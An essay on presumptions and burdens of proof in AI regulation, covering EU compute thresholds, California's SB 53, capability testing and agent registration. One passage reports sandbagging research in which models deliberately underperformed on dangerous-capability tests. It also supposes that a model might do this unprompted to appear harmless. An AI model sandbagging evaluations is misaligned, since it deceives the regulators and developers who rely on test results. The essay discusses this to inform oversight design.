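The leading case on how much evidence is enough is *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed to protect human health, and its producer, Pfizer, argued that the institutions had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary principle. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme. *Precautionary Principle: New Developments in the Case Law of the Court of First Instance* quotes the two limits the court set. A risk assessment need not provide conclusive evidence that the risk is real, but a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically unverified conjecture.

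A regulator of scoring tools would fail this test if it argued only that any program might contain a hidden statistical model. It would need some evidence that the tool may count as AI, such as score sheets full of odd decimals, and some evidence of harm, such as a pattern of successful appeals by claimants whom the tool had flagged. The comparison with *Pfizer* is limited because the Commission's communication is mainly about the environment and about human, animal and plant health, and losing a benefit payment is a different kind of harm. A legislature that wants precaution for scoring tools should write it into the law rather than rely on courts to extend the general principle.

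Precautionary measures are also supposed to be provisional. The European Commission keeps them in place as long as the scientific data are inadequate and the risk is too high, rather than until a set date. World trade rules on food safety also require a government that relies on such a measure to seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. A precautionary AI rule could do the same. If it makes a vendor keep logs because nobody has tested the tool, it could also require somebody to test it. Otherwise neither the regulator nor the vendor has much reason to resolve the doubt, and a temporary classification can become permanent.

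### "In cases of doubt" in medicines law

EU medicines law has the closest existing rule to a default for products whose legal status is unclear. Herbal capsules, vitamin drinks and medicated creams can resemble medicines as well as foods or cosmetics. A medicine needs authorisation before sale, while a food supplement usually doesn't, so firms have a reason to prefer the less regulated category, as the benefits vendor does when it calls its product a "rules engine" in a brochure.

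Since 2004, a clause in the main medicines directive has applied medicines law "in cases of doubt", where a product may meet the definitions of both a medicine and another regulated product. The clause reads like a precautionary default, and a German court treated it as one.

The case concerned capsules of fermented red rice, which the company Hecht-Pharma began selling in Germany as a food supplement in 2002. Each capsule contained 1.33 milligrams of monacolin K, the same substance as lovastatin, a prescription drug that lowers cholesterol. The label recommended one to three capsules a day, or up to about 4 milligrams, whereas doctors prescribe 10 to 80 milligrams of lovastatin a day. The local authority banned the capsules as an unauthorised medicine.

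A higher administrative court in Lower Saxony upheld the ban, even though nobody had shown with certainty that such a small dose had a pharmacological effect. The court noted that drugs of this kind can have serious side effects on muscles and kidneys, and that people often take more of a supplement than the label recommends. It held that in case of doubt it was enough that the product *could* be a medicine. On appeal, Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that was right and, if so, how probable it had to be that the product was a medicine.

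In *Hecht-Pharma v Bezirksregierung Lüneburg* (2009), the Court of Justice rejected the German reading. It held that the doubt clause applies only to a product that meets the definition of a medicine, and determines which law prevails if the product may also be something else. The clause does not cover a product that has not been scientifically shown to work as a medicine, even if that possibility cannot be ruled out. The court therefore did not have to say what degree of probability would be enough.

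Their reason matters for any default of this kind. The medicines directive protects trade between member states as well as health, and an overcautious reading would obstruct trade more than the health benefit justifies. Germany had already lost on this ground in *Commission v Germany* (2007), where the Court found that classifying garlic capsules as a medicine breached the rules on free movement of goods.

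In *Kwizda Pharma GmbH v Landeshauptmann von Wien* (2025), the Court confirmed its approach to the clause. The case concerned four products for urinary tract infections that an Austrian company sold as food for special medical purposes. García Vidal (2025), in *Borderline products and the precedence of medicinal product legislation*, draws two conditions from the judgment. The product must meet the definition of a medicine, and there must be doubt about whether it also belongs to another category. Kwizda's products met the first condition, but they were clearly not food for special medical purposes, so medicines law applied without the clause.

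The products counted as medicines because of how the company presented them. Under EU law, a product is a medicine either because of what it does or because its seller presents it as treating or preventing disease. The Court interprets the second ground broadly, to protect consumers from products that do not work as they expect. It is enough that an averagely well-informed consumer would get the definite impression that the product treats or prevents disease, even if the label never mentions a cure. The first ground requires scientific evidence of what the product does, and it was the one at issue for the red rice.

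The EU is now replacing the directive. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the new directive appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, with most provisions applying from December 2028. In the final compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), the preamble still gives medicines law priority when a product "fully falls within the definition" of a medicine and also meets the definition of another regulated product. It omits the words "in case of doubt", which were in the matching passage from 2004. This brings the preamble closer to *Hecht-Pharma*, but whether a doubt clause survives as a binding rule depends on the directive's article on scope.

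### A doubt clause for AI

Suppose the EU copied the 2004 clause into the AI Act, so that the Act applied in cases of doubt where software may be an AI system and may also fall under another law. If courts read it as they read the medicines clause, it would apply only after the software had been found to be an AI system. It would therefore not resolve the disputes over the benefits tool and OxRec, which are about whether each one is an AI system.

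A default presumption would help when a system is clearly AI but its vendor claims that another law governs it instead. This is a smaller problem for AI than for medicines. A product cannot legally be both a medicine and a food, so someone has to decide which it is. The AI Act usually applies alongside other product laws, so software in a medical device can be subject to both the Act and the medical device rules.

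A clause meant to cover doubtful systems would have to say so expressly. It might read: "Where a public authority uses software to score people, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its weights come from a statistical fit, the provider shall keep logs until it shows that they do not." This wording avoids the problem in *Hecht-Pharma* because it does not presuppose that the tool is AI. It also answers the question about probability that the Court never reached, though "reasonable grounds" would need explaining. It imposes only one manageable duty, so a court could still strike it down as disproportionate, but less easily than a clause that applied the whole Act to every doubtful program.

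The clause would not settle a dispute about the law, such as the one over OxRec, unless the drafters also decided whether fitting a formula to data statistically is enough to make it an AI system. If they left that open, countries could reach different answers. The Court accepted in *Hecht-Pharma* that one member state may find it proven that a product is a medicine while another does not.

Two other parts of medicines law may be more useful to AI lawmakers than the doubt clause. One is the presentation route. A vendor that advertises a simple formula as "AI-powered" could have to meet some AI duties because of its advertising, so the regulator would not need to examine the formula. This would not cover a vendor that calls a fitted model a "rules engine", and it would give vendors a reason to drop the word "AI" from their advertising. The other is a duty that the Court set out in *Kwizda*.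 If an authority that is not responsible for medicines comes to think that a product before it is a medicine, it must immediately tell the responsible authority. A city auditor or data protection office that suspects a scoring tool is AI could have the same duty to tell the AI regulator.

### No data, no market

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, which took effect in 2007, reversed the burden of proof for a whole industry. Previously, authorities generally had to show that an older chemical was dangerous before they could restrict it. The EU's list had about 100,000 such chemicals, and officials had selected only 141 for priority assessment. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data. The law bars sales without this data, under the heading "No data, no market", whereas California's Proposition 65 lets a business keep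 selling if it posts a warning.

The reversal led companies to file nearly 90,000 registrations for more than 21,000 substances by the last deadline for older chemicals, in 2018. But Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment examined files for chemicals sold in the largest volumes and reported in 2015 that more than half failed to meet at least one of the requirements it checked.

The registration procedure helps explain this. The EU's chemicals agency must check that a file is complete before it issues a registration number, but under REACH this check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data. A company could therefore enter the market with a weak study, or a weak justification for not doing one, and correct it only if the agency later examined the file in depth. The agency originally had to examine at least 5% of files this way, and the Commission raised the minimum to 20%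 in 2020.

A rule of "no records, no sale" for scoring tools would probably have the same problem. The vendor would submit a document describing where the tool's weights came from, a clerk would check that the form was complete, and the city would buy the tool. These documents would be useful only if inspectors checked enough of them against the software.

REACH also differs from AI laws in that a company can usually tell whether it has to register, because it knows what it sells and can weigh it. REACH shifts the burden of proving that a substance is safe onto companies, but there is rarely much doubt about whether the substance is a chemical. An AI rule could offer the same clarity by requiring registration of any software that a public authority uses to score more than, say, 1,000 people a year. Companies that sell the same component could share the work of registering it, as companies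 that register the same chemical do.

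## Presuming that a model or agent is highly capable

Claude and GPT-6 are clearly AI, but people disagree about how much each new version can do, and several laws reserve their heaviest duties for the most capable models. Development records can show whether someone fitted the benefits tool's weights to data, but even complete training records may not show whether a model can break into a company's network. Testing may show this, but some duties, such as guarding the model against theft, have to start before testing ends. Lawmakers have therefore looked for a basic fact that a developer can count in advance. Most have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

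### The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because these capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

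The European Commission's *Article 52*, the consolidated text of July 2026, sets out what happens when a model crosses the line:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that the model will cross it, and supplies the information that shows this.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
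3. If the provider fails to demonstrate this, the Commission rejects the arguments and the model stays in the category.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category and keeps it up to date.

The provider carries the burden of persuasion, which is the effect Morgan thought a presumption should have. Its argument must also be specific to its model, so a general objection that 10^25 operations is no longer a remarkable amount would not be enough. A provider would have a stronger case if it had used 2 × 10^25 operations, wasted half of them on a failed training run, and ended up with a model no better than others trained with a twentieth as many. Test scores compared with those of the leading models would be good evidence.

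The Act's drafting has a small mismatch, because it presumes capabilities but requires the provider to disprove risks. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, a systemic risk is one specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. A provider could therefore try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but has very few users. The second argument is weaker, since a model with few users can still do foreseeable harm and may gain many more users within a month.

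No provider is publicly known to have attempted a rebuttal. Article 52 does not require anyone to publish the arguments, so there may have been attempts that never became public. Providers also have little incentive to try, because they would have to tell the Commission in writing that an expensive new model is not especially capable while telling customers that it is.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a provider's arguments and does not specify whether the provider's duties wait for the answer. Providers whose models the Commission has designated under a separate power can request reassessment from six months after the decision, if they have new reasons. The article gives no such right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission rejected. If the Commission accepts the arguments, nothing in the article makes the exemption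 lapse.

Under its separate power, the Commission can designate models below the compute line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It uses criteria in Annex XIII such as test results, the size of the training data and the number of users. Under one criterion, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The compute line therefore sets only a model's default status in the EU. A provider has to make the case for taking a model above the line out of the category, as the Commission does for adding one below it.

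### The 10^26 definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law makes no exception for a weak model above the threshold and has no provision for adding a strong one below it. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model even if it can take over a company's network.

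This is a definition, and the legislature wrote it as one rather than as a conclusive presumption. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

New York's RAISE Act has moved towards California's wording. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the December version as also covering models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The insurance publisher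 IRMI now gives a definition that follows California's, apparently without the distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the Act now defines large developers by revenue rather than compute.

| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Legal form | Presumption | Definition |
| Can a weak model above the line escape? | Yes, if the provider proves its case | No |
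| Can a strong model below the line come in? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | Only if the legislature changes the law |

With a numerical definition, a developer knows before it starts training whether the law will apply, and nobody has to argue with a regulator about what "advanced" means. But somebody has to keep the number up to date. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the final bill removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition. Instead, the Department of Technology sends recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department has to consider, including whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether anybody other than the developer can check.

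### Capable models below the line

Early commentators expected the thresholds to cover more and more models. Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) of "scope creep" as computing power became cheaper. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

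The opposite problem has turned up sooner. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably fewer. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN reports in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic staff confirmed the figure includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

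Those models are therefore not frontier models under California law. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guesses that its largest models are above it. But developers have to publish a report only for each frontier model, so the law would not have required one for most of the year's Claude releases. The public has lost little so far, since Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway. However, the legislature passed SB 53 partly because it found voluntary reporting inconsistent, and a developer less willing to report could use the same gap.

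In the EU, the disclosure does not settle whether a Claude model is presumed highly capable. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be, because it is above the threshold, but one trained with 9 × 10^24 would be treated as highly capable only if the Commission designated it. A presumption backed by a power of designation therefore handles efficiently trained models better than a definition alone, provided that the Commission notices them.

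More efficient training can quickly make a fixed compute threshold inaccurate. Nesov guesses that the training methods that became available in 2026 give about three times as much capability for the same compute. If such a gain came every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched in three years with 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Meanwhile, companies that train less efficiently would keep crossing them. A fixed threshold can therefore become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time, and raising or lowering it fixes only one of the two errors.

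Outsiders also find it hard to tell which side of a compute threshold a model is on. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* stated that no model met the 10^26 threshold and that the current generation was several orders of magnitude below it. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26, and Kaplan's article later worked through how the true figure could be a quarter of that, which would be below the threshold. Anyone with a few score sheets can see that a vendor uses software to score people, but training compute is visible mainly to the developer and whoever rents it the computers. As a basic fact, training compute is therefore hard to verify in some of the same ways as the fact it is supposed to establish.

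Even the developer's own compute total depends on what it counts, so two honest counts could put the same model on different sides of the same threshold. When the EU drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training used 90% to 99% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now use a lot of compute for later stages and for having other models write training data. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate such data. SB 53 mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one.

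### Better starting facts

Compute is still of some use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that regulators should use it to pick out models for notification and closer evaluation, then base the choice of safeguards on those evaluations. This is sensible under the threshold formula, because notifying a regulator places very little burden on a developer.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the law professor Gillian Hadfield (2026) gives a different reason for setting a threshold. In 2023, she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register any model larger than the biggest then available. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much compute and data they had used, how they had tested the model and what they knew about its risks, but they would not have to meet any standard. The threshold marks the limit of the government's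 knowledge, which is easier to locate than the point where models become dangerous. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government would not have to find every unregistered model itself.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes obligations for frontier developers based on both compute and company size. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, it covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's, but small firms are exempt. The proposal would cover some of the Claude models that California's rules miss, but not a cheap and dangerous model from a start-up.

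Another candidate is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for shared limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes one reaction that loss is better than compute because it reflects gains in efficiency. A model that learns more from the same compute has a lower loss. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Another drawback is that developers measure the loss of their own models.

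Because no single measure identifies every highly capable model, a law could presume that a model is highly capable if it meets any one of several criteria: training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations, a loss below a set figure, a high score on a public test, or a large number of business users. A very capable model trained with relatively little compute would not meet the first criterion but would probably meet the third. This approach would also cover more weak models, so it makes sense only if their developers can rebut the presumption at a reasonable cost.

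### When a laboratory cannot rule a capability out

The large laboratories already apply a presumption of this kind to their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some developers name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people build biological weapons, and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Such a commitment needs a rule for when tests are inconclusive.

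In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger security and tighter controls on use to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could do this but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

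Both companies treated their models as dangerous because no test had shown that they were safe, which reverses the usual default of presuming a model safe until a test shows otherwise. This comes closer to "prove safety first" than to "act on a threat". Neither company acted on pure conjecture, though, because their models had been getting steadily better at the relevant biology. The safeguards were also narrow. Anthropic's new filters targeted questions about weapons, so most users would hardly notice them and a mistaken presumption would do fairly little harm.

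In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as reaching the threshold for help with existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel ones. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in capabilities. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the top level of its scale.

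In each of these cases, a company is making a decision about its own product under a policy that it wrote and can change. If it finds a presumption inconvenient, it can decide that its tests are good enough after all. A law that presumed a capability until it was ruled out would need to specify which tests count and have someone other than the company judge the results.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

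A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may be incapable or the testers may have asked it in the wrong way.

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a new model can do something dangerous. They run a test that catches 60% of capable models and never flags an incapable one, and it doesn't flag this model. Out of 100 models with the same odds, the test would leave 50 incapable and 20 capable ones unflagged, so the chance that this one is capable is 20 in 70, or 29%. If the test caught 95% of capable models, the chance would be about 5%. Under the illustrative 10% threshold, only the second result would lift the duty to keep logs. But nobody knows which of the two tests they have, because measuring how often a test misses capable models requires another way of knowing which models are capable.

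Part of the difficulty is elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best with good instructions, tools and supporting software. This can matter as much as the model itself. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that at the start of 2026 simply equipped systems would solve 54% of the problems in a well-known set of programming tasks, and the best-equipped ones 87%. On those figures, a tester with a simple set-up would miss much of what a determined user could get the model to do.

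Users also have more time than testers. A commenter on the older forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that a government evaluator, which seemed to have had only shallow access to a model, might miss a dangerous ability that users would later draw out with methods developed after the test. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can take them back when such a method appears.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while answering ordinary questions normally, and both could do it. A developer that wanted a low score could give such instructions or train the model to behave that way, and a model with its own reason to appear harmless might do so without being told. A regulator who accepts a low score as rebutting the presumption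 of high capability should at least find out who prepared the model for the test.

Testers are also losing the easiest way to prove that a model can't do something, which is to find an easy step that it fails. If making a weapon takes ten steps and a model can't manage an easy one, it can't do the whole job, and testers can stop there. This works only as long as there are easy steps that models fail. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that companies justify releasing models partly by setting an upper limit on the risk, and that the tests able to supply such a limit are running out. Once a model passes all of them, only long and expensive trials remain, such as having novices work through the steps of an attack with and without the model's help. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has argued more broadly that capability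 tests are not on track to play the role that policymakers expect.

A developer cannot test every possible instruction, so the law has to specify which tests and how much effort are enough, and treat the result as provisional.

### An expiry date for findings of incapacity

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, show how fast such an answer can go out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December, reports results on the institute's hardest test network, a hardened imitation of a company's network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded there, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through in every completed run without human help.

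The conditions favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real company with a security team would be harder to attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the summer would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do against such networks by the winter.

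The results are weaker evidence of whether GPT-5.6 Sol itself could get in with better tools. That calls for two rules. First, a finding that a model lacks a capability should never carry over to its successor. Second, even for the same model, the finding should lapse after a set time, or sooner if a comparable model succeeds or someone publishes a better elicitation method.

How long it should last depends on how far short the model fell. The evaluator METR measures time horizons, the length of task, in a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours for public models. If the trend continues, a developer's newest models will reach a level *M* times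 higher than today's after

3.6 × log₂ *M* months.

Suppose a regulator worries about models that can do 200-hour tasks. Those tasks are about 7.4 times as long as the best current models can manage, so a finding that a developer's models are below that threshold would hold for about ten months. If the threshold were 54 hours, the finding would hold for 3.6 months. In both cases, a year would be too long for a certificate to remain valid. The regulator should shorten the period further because the trend may speed up and, as the rest of METR's title warns, capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The formula is more relevant to a developer's line of models, where the next model may be very different, than to a single model that nobody changes.

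When a finding expires, the presumption applies again until someone repeats the test. Repeating an existing test need not be expensive. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the institute's network cost $168, excluding staff and the work of building the network. Rerunning old tests with new tools every few months would be a small expense for a developer that wants to stay out of a costly category.

Article 52 puts its time limit on the wrong decision for this purpose. Providers of designated models may ask to leave the category after six months, by which point the time horizons METR measures would have more than tripled, but the Commission has no deadline for reassessing a model it has removed from the category.

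### Signs that a system is an agent

A model's danger also depends on what it is connected to. The same model can answer questions in one office and run purchasing in another. Hadfield defines an AI agent as a system that can take fairly general instructions, make a plan and carry it out by itself with tools that affect the world, for example by sending an email, signing a contract or running code.

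Outsiders cannot easily see the system's planning because it happens internally. Several related features are much easier to observe, but ordinary software has each of them too.

| Observable fact | Who can see it | Ordinary software with the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| It can use tools, such as email or a database | The deployer, which grants the permissions | A program that sends out form letters |
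| It has its own credentials | The deployer and the services it logs in to | A nightly backup |
| It can spend money | The deployer, its bank and its suppliers | A standing order for the rent |
| It acts without a person's approval | The deployer, from its logs | A spam filter |

A payroll program can use tools to change outside records, spend money and take a series of actions without approval, but it is not an agent, because a programmer fixed every step in advance. A workable presumption might therefore be that software counts as an agent if it is built on a general-purpose model, has tools that can change something outside it, and can spend money or take a series of actions without approval. The deployer could rebut this by showing that the model only fills in a form at one step of a fixed procedure.

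Suppose the city that bought the benefits tool now adds an assistant built on a large language model. It reads new claims, emails people about missing payslips and suspends payments when they do not reply. The city cannot see how the model works, but it gave the assistant its login and decided what it may do without asking for approval. As the deployer, the city, rather than the vendor, has the facts about the assistant's access and permissions and should have to produce them.

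*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From lowest to highest, the user is an operator who directs the work, a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who is needed only for certain steps, or an observer who can do little more than watch and stop the agent. The paper treats autonomy as a choice that designers make, separate from how capable the system is. A law could apply its presumption from the approver level upward, since the agent does most of the work on its own at that level.

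But a caseworker can approve suspensions without reviewing them. One who approves 400 in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each. The city's logs would show this, and a rule could disregard approvals given too quickly for anyone to have read the file. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) suggests another check, which scores the code connecting a model to its tools by the impact it allows and the oversight it provides for, without running the agent. An inspector could do this before the city switches the assistant on, as long as the city or its supplier hands over the code.

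A city official who ticks a box marked "send without asking" may immediately turn an ordinary assistant into an agent, even though the model and supplier stay the same. A yearly review would miss this change, so the deployer should have to reconsider the system's status whenever its permissions change or are split among several programs that work together.

### Registering agents

Hadfield proposes registering agents so that people who deal with them know whom to sue. If an agent orders 5,000 office chairs and nobody pays, the furniture company has to find the person behind it. The law has already solved this problem for companies, which are also artificial actors. To do business in a US state, a company registers an address and names somebody to receive legal papers, so a creditor does not have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield would similarly require each agent to have a public,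 lasting and traceable identity linked to an accountable person or firm. If legislators let agents own property and make contracts in their own names, the same register would record their assets and obligations.

When Hadfield wrote about the agents of mid-2025, a user still had to enter a name and card details for each purchase, which made the person behind the agent easy to find. The need for a register grows as users stop entering these details.

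Those who deal with agents would enforce the rule because, as with models, they would face penalties if they failed to check an agent's registration. It would therefore be hard for an unregistered agent to buy anything, and revoking a registration would work as an off-switch. But a supplier that receives an order through its website may not know whether a person, a script or an agent sent it, so the law would have to give the supplier a default. It could presume that any automated customer that negotiates or changes its order in reply to messages is an agent, and let the supplier rely on a registration number or on a named person who accepts responsibility.

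A broad presumption is justified for registration because the owner of a harmless script who registers it unnecessarily loses only a few minutes. One user can start dozens of agents in an afternoon and close them by evening, so it would be more practical to register the responsible person and the type of agent than every copy. Revocation needs stronger evidence than registration because if the city's assistant loses its registration by mistake, it stops sending the emails that tell claimants which payslip is missing.

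## How a presumption is rebutted

These mistakes do less damage when they can be corrected quickly. Suppose a law presumes that the benefits tool is AI, and the vendor finds the minutes of the meeting where caseworkers chose the weights. How much the minutes help depends on who reads them and when.

A vendor that may judge its own evidence can end the presumption on the day it files a form. If a regulator has to approve the evidence first, the presumption lasts until approval. Reviewing 1,000 files in advance, at two working days each, would keep about ten officials busy for a year. Self-assessment takes the regulator almost no work at first, but a false claim stands until somebody checks it. If inspectors check one file in 20 each year, about 86% of the false claims will still stand after three years.

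The law must also specify what counts as evidence, whether outsiders can see it, how long the result lasts and what happens to a vendor that lied. These choices affect one another. Self-assessment is safer when the claims are public, because a competitor or a claimant's lawyer may notice a false one before an inspector does. And the disagreement between Thayer and Morgan over how much evidence a vendor needs matters little in practice if nobody reads the vendor's filings.

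### Four ways out of the high-risk category

The AI Act has no presumption about whether software is AI, but it has one about whether an AI system is high-risk. Under *Article 6*, a system meant for one of the uses listed in Annex III counts as high-risk unless its provider concludes that it meets at least one of four conditions and therefore poses no significant risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines include examples of these conditions.

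| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking applications, or marking documents as "less useful" |
| It improves the result of work a person has finished | Polishing the wording of a completed promotion report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished assessment without proper human review | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
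| It prepares for an assessment | Showing a caseworker the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on a particular claim |

All four conditions concern the system's task, which a provider can describe from its own design documents. So they are easier to establish than the limits of a large model's abilities, which a developer may have to show to rebut the compute presumption.

A small difference in what software does can still decide whether it is exempt. According to Data Protection Report (2026), software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and skills may be exempt, while software that works out the required skills itself is not. Programs that extract details from CVs or schedule interviews are exempt.

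The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also treats the list of conditions as complete, so a provider whose system is harmless for some other reason cannot use the exemption. A provider that meets a condition does not have to prove separately that its system is harmless. This approach makes the outcome easier to predict but keeps some harmless systems in the category. Under the Act, the Commission may add a condition when there is concrete and reliable evidence that some systems in the category pose no significant risk, and it must delete one when such evidence shows that keeping it would reduce people's protection.

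A provider cannot rebut the presumption by adding a person who approves the output. In the European Commission's view, human involvement does not change what a system is for. It matters only as evidence that the system performs a procedural or preparatory task or merely improves finished work.

### Why the benefits tool cannot use them

The vendor of the benefits tool would meet none of the four conditions. The tool gives each claim a score, which determines which claims officials check. The European Commission's high-risk examples include a very similar system, which flags benefit applications as possibly fraudulent before a caseworker takes over. The Commission reasons that a flag can itself lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension, so the system influences access to benefits even though a person makes the final decision.

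The vendor could not claim the exemption even if the tool met a condition, because the exemption excludes any listed system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their reliability, health or economic situation. Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, but predicting how they will behave is. The benefits tool therefore profiles claimants, because it uses their details to predict fraud. A customs system that estimates a shipment's risk from its container number, route and description does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

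The presumption cannot be rebutted for systems that profile people. This rule covers too many systems if some profiling is trivial, but it spares regulators from reading arguments that lawmakers have already decided to reject.

The vendor can still deny that the tool is AI at all, since Article 6 applies only to AI systems. The Act requires no filing for that claim, whereas a provider that admits its system is AI but considers it low-risk has to write an assessment and enter the system in a public register. A regulator therefore cannot find doubtful systems that vendors call "rules engines" by searching the registered exemptions. A presumption about AI status would need its own filing, in which the vendor explained where the weights came from.

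### A public register without the reasons

A provider that relies on one of the four conditions must write its assessment before releasing the system. The European Commission expects the assessment to state the system's purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider keeps the assessment and shares it with an authority on request.

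activeMind.legal's *Article 49* requires providers to register themselves and their exempt systems in a public EU database before release. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty for exempt systems. It argued that registration is a disproportionate burden for systems that are not high-risk, and that providers would still have to document their assessments. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that abolishing the duty would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

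Parliament and the governments kept the duty to register but shortened the form. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, calls registration crucial for "effective market surveillance and public accountability", but says that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate.

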